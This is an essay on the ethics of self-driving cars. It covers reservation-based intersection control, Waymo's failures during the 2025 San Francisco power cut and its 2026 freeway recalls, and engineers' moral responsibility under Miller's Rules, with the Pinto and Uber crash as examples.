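Suppose a northbound car and an eastbound car both need the same 4-metre-wide square. Each car is 5 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so each occupies the square for $(4+5)/10 = 0.9$ seconds. The northbound car sends its request first and reserves the square from 10.0 to 10.9 seconds on the controller's clock. The eastbound car then requests 10.5 to 11.4 seconds, and the controller rejects the request because the times overlap.

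If the controller also adds a margin of 0.3 seconds, the eastbound car can enter the square at 11.2, 0.7 seconds later than planned. If the car is 100 metres away when it gets the refusal, it only has to average about 34 km/h on the approach instead of 36, and neither car has to stop. The same method could settle the merge in Scenario One, since the controller would break the tie.

A human driver can't reliably keep to a time slot shorter than a second. Borenstein and colleagues ask whether such a system would require every car to be at Level 5, and how it would "dispatch" pedestrians and cyclists. Dresner and Stone later combined reservations with traffic lights for human drivers. The combination is workable, but every green light for a human driver closes part of the junction to reservations, so the savings shrink as the number of human drivers grows. Borenstein and colleagues think that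 making it safer to mix self-driving and human-driven cars may require severe restrictions on human driving on most public roads. Such restrictions could meet strong opposition in the United States, where many people regard driving as a form of freedom. A city would also have to pay for the controller, and perhaps for backup traffic lights.

The controller also has to decide who goes first. Borenstein and colleagues cite Miloš Mladenović and Tristram McPherson, who argued in 2016 that this is a question of social justice, because traffic control might, for example, give a car priority over a pedestrian. Dresner and Stone's basic rule is first come, first served, so a bus with 40 passengers must wait for a car with one occupant if the car sent its request a moment earlier. A rule that minimised everybody's total delay would let the bus through, but where a quiet side street meets a busy main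 road, it could leave somebody on the side street waiting for a very long time. Mladenović and McPherson wanted to balance efficiency against equal access, and suggested giving travellers non-monetary credits to use for priority on the trips that mattered most to them.

Ordinary traffic lights involve the same choices, since an engineer decides how long pedestrians wait. A reservation system can discriminate much more finely, between individual vehicles and even their passengers. It could also leave out anyone without a device to send a request.

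The intersection controller could also fail. Borenstein and colleagues expect "normal" failures in such a complex system, and ask whether the worst case would involve head-on collisions. The reservation rule gives some protection, because if the controller stops responding, cars without reservations stay out and traffic backs up. It would be more dangerous if the controller gave two cars the same square at the same time, or if a car broke down in the middle while others were crossing at speed.

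### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos on social media showed Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The outage tested how driverless cars behave when ordinary signals fail. We can't infer from it how a managed intersection would fail, because San Francisco's lights do not assign reservations.

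Borenstein and colleagues had warned that treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, works only if drivers know the convention and follow it. Waymo designed its cars to follow it, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer.

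In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Requests from cars can back up quickly. In a made-up example, ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes for an answer.

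Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

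The location of some stops matters more than the total number. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025).

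This is good evidence for looking beyond the single car. Asking for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out is sensible for one car, and a test of one car would probably have counted it as a success. It became a problem because hundreds of cars relied on the same remote workers at once. Borenstein and colleagues had asked how far cars at a managed junction should be able to decide for themselves if the central system malfunctioned. Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests for confirmation surge. It also tells its cars about power cuts, so that they can decide more for themselves and ask less often.

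### Trains instead

Borenstein and colleagues ask, but leave open, whether improving rail and light rail might be more practical than encouraging everybody to use self-driving cars. They argue that a fleet of Level 5 cars would probably need "smart" roads and a lot of private land, which governments would have to buy compulsorily. Rail already exists in many places, often on its own tracks, and some trains run without drivers.

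Their main example is the Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed railway, which they say has had no reported accidental deaths connected to its operation since it opened in 1964. This is not quite right, because in December 1995 a 17-year-old student died at Mishima station after a closing door trapped his fingers and the train dragged him along the platform. When they wrote, no passenger had died in a derailment or collision, which is still a remarkable record for half a century of high-speed trains.

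The Shinkansen's safety record owes a lot to separation from other traffic, since its trains never meet cyclists or drivers who are texting. But a separate line needs land and a lot of money, and it does not take people to their front doors. Light rail that runs along streets loses much of this separation. The cost comparison has also shifted since 2017, because robotaxis now operate on ordinary streets without the smart roads that Borenstein and colleagues expected. Rail remains a serious alternative on busy routes, where one train can replace hundreds of cars, but it would be a poor substitute for many of the scattered trips that people make by car.

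## What engineers are responsible for

Borenstein and colleagues close their article by asking what an engineer at Waymo or Tesla is responsible for, given that she does not decide matters such as whether a city builds a railway. They approach the question using two of the five Rules that Miller's committee drew up in 2010.

Under Rule 1, people who design, develop or deploy a "computing artifact" (a product that runs a program) are morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with everyone else who designs, develops, deploys or knowingly uses it. Under Rule 4, they act responsibly only if they make "a reasonable effort" to take into account the sociotechnical systems around it.

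The argument for Rule 1 is that developers know in detail how the cars work, so they can make informed predictions about what many such cars will do together. Borenstein and colleagues admit these predictions will be imperfect. Nobody knows how people inside a Level 3 car will behave, and every new kind of interaction adds to what a company would have to test. If each of the 44 companies working on the cars in 2017 had put one model on the road, there would have been 946 pairs of models (44 × 43 / 2) to test against each other, and more after each software update. Still, Borenstein and colleagues think it is indefensible to give up on moral responsibility just because it is hard to trace after a crash. They want engineers to accept it from the start as part of designing a car.

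Borenstein, Herkert and Miller defend Rule 4 by arguing that a safety feature may work well or badly depending on the people and situations the car encounters. How will the car react to roadworks, a funeral procession, a sports crowd or a natural disaster? Can it tell a person hailing a taxi from a police officer ordering it to stop? To answer such questions, companies would have to consult city planners, psychologists, lawyers and others, which takes time and money. Borenstein and colleagues think companies should have done this before putting the cars on public roads.

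The Rules matter most where there is little law. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1985 that fast-moving technologies often create "policy vacuums", in which existing laws and customs don't fit them. Borenstein and colleagues thought self-driving cars had created one, because they knew of no law that set a minimum testing standard for Levels 3 to 5.

Traffic tickets are a simple example of a policy vacuum. Traffic law generally assumes that a car has a driver, so it was unclear whom the police should cite when an empty robotaxi made an illegal turn. California has partly filled this gap. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can cite the company that owns the car. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can require a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

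### The Ford Pinto

In a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose rear fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind, the philosopher Richard De George put the main responsibility for correcting such problems on regulators. He argued that engineers must at least meet the safety standards of their time, and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he did not think engineers should generally have to risk their careers by challenging their managers' decisions.

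In their June 2017 article, Borenstein and colleagues argue that engineers are responsible for more than meeting legal standards. The Ford Pinto met the rear-end collision standards of its day, but people still died. Standards also tend to lag behind new technology, and a company that waits for a regulator or a lawsuit may not act until somebody gets hurt.

There is another reason to reject it, which Borenstein, Herkert and Miller don't give. De George thought engineers had a duty to go public only if they had documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that publicity would prevent the harm. An engineer could meet these conditions for a badly placed fuel tank, but rarely for a bad interaction between two companies' cars. A Waymo engineer cannot read Tesla's code, so her duty has to begin earlier, in design and testing.

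Borenstein and colleagues wanted each company to show that its system would not make the roads less safe, through monitored test-track trials that included rival brands and human drivers. They compared this to what drug companies must do before selling a drug.

Test tracks could not show that much. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. If $r$ is the human rate, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

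$$\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A track test could reveal that a self-driving car merges badly, but it could not show that the car would reduce road deaths. Drug companies have a similar problem and end up testing on people, though those people consent.

Delay can also lead to more deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) point out in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that cutting road deaths by even 5% would save hundreds of people a year in a country like the United States. Borenstein and colleagues accept that their trials would slow adoption, but they don't weigh the delay against the lives that safer cars might save.

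### Who is to blame at the merge

In the 2018 teaching case based on Scenario One, the cars collide both with and without V2V. Borenstein and colleagues ask students how much responsibility belongs to Car A's driver, the designer of each car, the designer of the V2V system and the regulators.

A commentary published with the cases suggests considering who caused the crash, whom it would be fair to blame, and what we can expect of people in each role. Without V2V, the commentary assigns more responsibility to Car A's driver than to Car B's, because her car is only at Level 3 and she should have been paying attention. With V2V, it shifts responsibility from the drivers to the designers of the communication system. A merge is a fairly normal situation that such a system ought to handle, so the drivers could reasonably leave it to their cars.

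The first verdict repeats the 2017 article's mistake of expecting a Level 3 driver to supervise throughout. If Car A never prompted its driver to take over, much of the blame moves to the car's designer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that blaming somebody for a death she had no real chance to prevent is a form of defamation. They also doubt that idle drivers could stay alert for something as rare as an accident. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, or roughly one every 97 years for somebody who drives 15,000 km a year.

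The second verdict depends on what went wrong. If a message arrived late or gave a false position, the V2V designer is the obvious person to blame. If the messages were accurate but the cars collided because nobody had decided which should go first, the fault lies with the manufacturers, who could have agreed on a rule, or with a regulator, who could have imposed one. Rule 1 doesn't help much with the regulator, who doesn't design, develop, deploy or use the car.

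### Objections to the Rules

If five parties share responsibility for a crash, each may feel only one-fifth responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Borenstein and colleagues answer it in their June 2017 article with Rule 2, under which responsibility is not "a zero-sum game", so involving more people does not reduce anyone's share.

This seems right about blame. If two engineers could each have prevented a crash with a little care, neither is less careless because of the other. But it doesn't hold for compensation, which is a fixed sum that somebody has to pay. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of self-driving cars could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose a similar risk on others. Manufacturers would still need some liability, or they would have less reason to make their cars safer.

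Another objection is that "foreseeable" and "reasonable" are vague. Borenstein and colleagues concede that people will argue about what a designer should have foreseen, and that a foreseeable use need not be an intended one. "Reasonable effort" is even harder to define, so a company could hire one sociologist and claim to have complied with Rule 4. Borenstein and colleagues ask for "honest and sincere efforts", but outsiders can't easily check sincerity. Experience does make the terms more definite, though, because after one car has driven into a closed lane, nobody can call the next case unforeseeable.

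The objection about power is harder to answer. Borenstein and colleagues distinguish designers, who make decisions such as whether the car will rely on its user, from coders, who mostly carry out those decisions. They say designers keep their duties "even in the face of external pressure" from management. But they do not explain how an engineer can resist that pressure when she might lose her job, which is why De George excused her. Their 2020 article on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes called for engineers to have a stronger voice inside large organisations, more involvement from professional societies, and more teaching about moral courage.

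### People outside the car

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the clearest test of these ideas. She was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) begin *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* with this crash, which they date to 18 March 2019, a year too late.

The car's system determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. It relied on the employee at the controls to act, but had not designed the system to alert her. At about 40 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.3 seconds, so braking immediately could have cut much of its speed.

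This was a poor design under Rule 4, even if every component worked as Uber intended. Engineers relied on a human to prevent a crash as a last resort, but gave her no warning when she needed to act. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she was supposed to be watching the road, but she had no say in how the braking worked.

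Borenstein and colleagues worry that companies will also shift responsibility to people outside the car. They cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who said people should be told to "please be lawful and please be considerate" around self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, but now would do so only if everybody else changed their behaviour.

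Bicycles, for example, move faster than pedestrians and are harder for sensors to recognise than cars. Companies could improve their sensors until self-driving cars are at least as safe around cyclists as human drivers are, or governments could require cyclists to carry electronic beacons. Borenstein and colleagues find requiring beacons ethically problematic. Some cyclists would forget the beacon or be unable to afford it. If designers came to rely on beacons, anyone without one could be in more danger than before. Beacons may also compromise privacy.

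It can be fair to ask cyclists to take precautions. Many places already require them to use lights at night, though a driver who hits an unlit cyclist may still be at fault. A regulator could likewise treat beacons as extra protection and require cars to pass their safety tests without relying on them.

### Police, roadworks and crowds in 2026

Nine years after Borenstein and colleagues asked how the cars would handle crowds, construction and police gestures, Waymo had trouble with all of them.

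On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people nearby lost mobile phone service, and Philip Koopman pointed out that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to help 100 cars stuck at once. The same shortage contributed to the problems during the December 2025 power cut.

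The problems with roadworks started earlier in the year. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company updated the software to handle closures better and was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways by the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

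The update did not solve the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, when three cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass police conducting a traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind it. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

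California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return. In 2017, Borenstein and colleagues wanted a similar demonstration before deployment.

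Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent fix as of 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerned hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had apparently interpreted the gesture correctly, which Borenstein and colleagues had doubted it could do, but it did not keep following the directions once the officer was out of view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem by 6 November.

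### What crash rates measure

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in his report on the recalls. To make such comparisons, Waymo's researchers divide crashes of a given severity by miles driven, and do the same for human drivers using police reports and traffic data from the same areas. They also adjust for differences in where the cars drive and for minor human crashes that nobody reports. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million driverless miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

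A 95% reduction means that if human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars would have had one. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but a gap this large would remain even if the human benchmark were off by a good deal. The result is much better evidence about ordinary driving than a collection of viral videos.

The figure is less informative about freeways because Waymo began offering public rides on them only in November 2025. It also excludes events that do not end in a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance or the 11 closed-lane incidents, in which nobody was hurt.

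We can't use the 11 incidents to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly in the same weeks, or how often human drivers make the same mistake. The lack of injuries isn't very reassuring. If each incident had carried a 24% chance of injuring somebody, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no injuries in all 11, assuming the incidents were independent.

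Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think a large fall in deaths is a powerful reason to promote self-driving cars, provided that the cars do not raise the risk for any identifiable group. Road workers could be such a group, because they depend on closed lanes staying empty. Waymo's cars could be much safer for almost everybody and still be more dangerous for road workers.

### When one company runs the fleet

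Borenstein and colleagues wrote mainly about privately owned cars, whose manufacturers, owners and drivers share responsibility. A robotaxi has no driver, and its passenger controls little besides the destination. Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars, and decides where they operate and how many people answer the cars' requests for help. Under Rule 1, most of the responsibility therefore belongs to people in one company.

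This makes it easier to know whom to hold accountable, but the problem of many hands remains within the company. A software engineer may know that cars will request help in a crowd but have no control over how many remote assistants Waymo employs. Rule 4 applies at least as much to the manager who sets that number.

A single operator can also act quickly. California's order covered only its own freeways, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). With private cars, a regulator might have had to deal with several manufacturers and thousands of owners. Waymo can also spread the cost of crashes across all its fares, which achieves much of what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted from shared insurance.

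The disadvantage is that cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next will probably get it right, but three Waymos drove into the same work zone. A working software update can correct the whole fleet at once. Late in 2025 Waymo released an update to make its cars wait for stopped school buses, but according to Claims Journal, most of the known violations came afterwards. Federal investigators are now examining whether the update failed.
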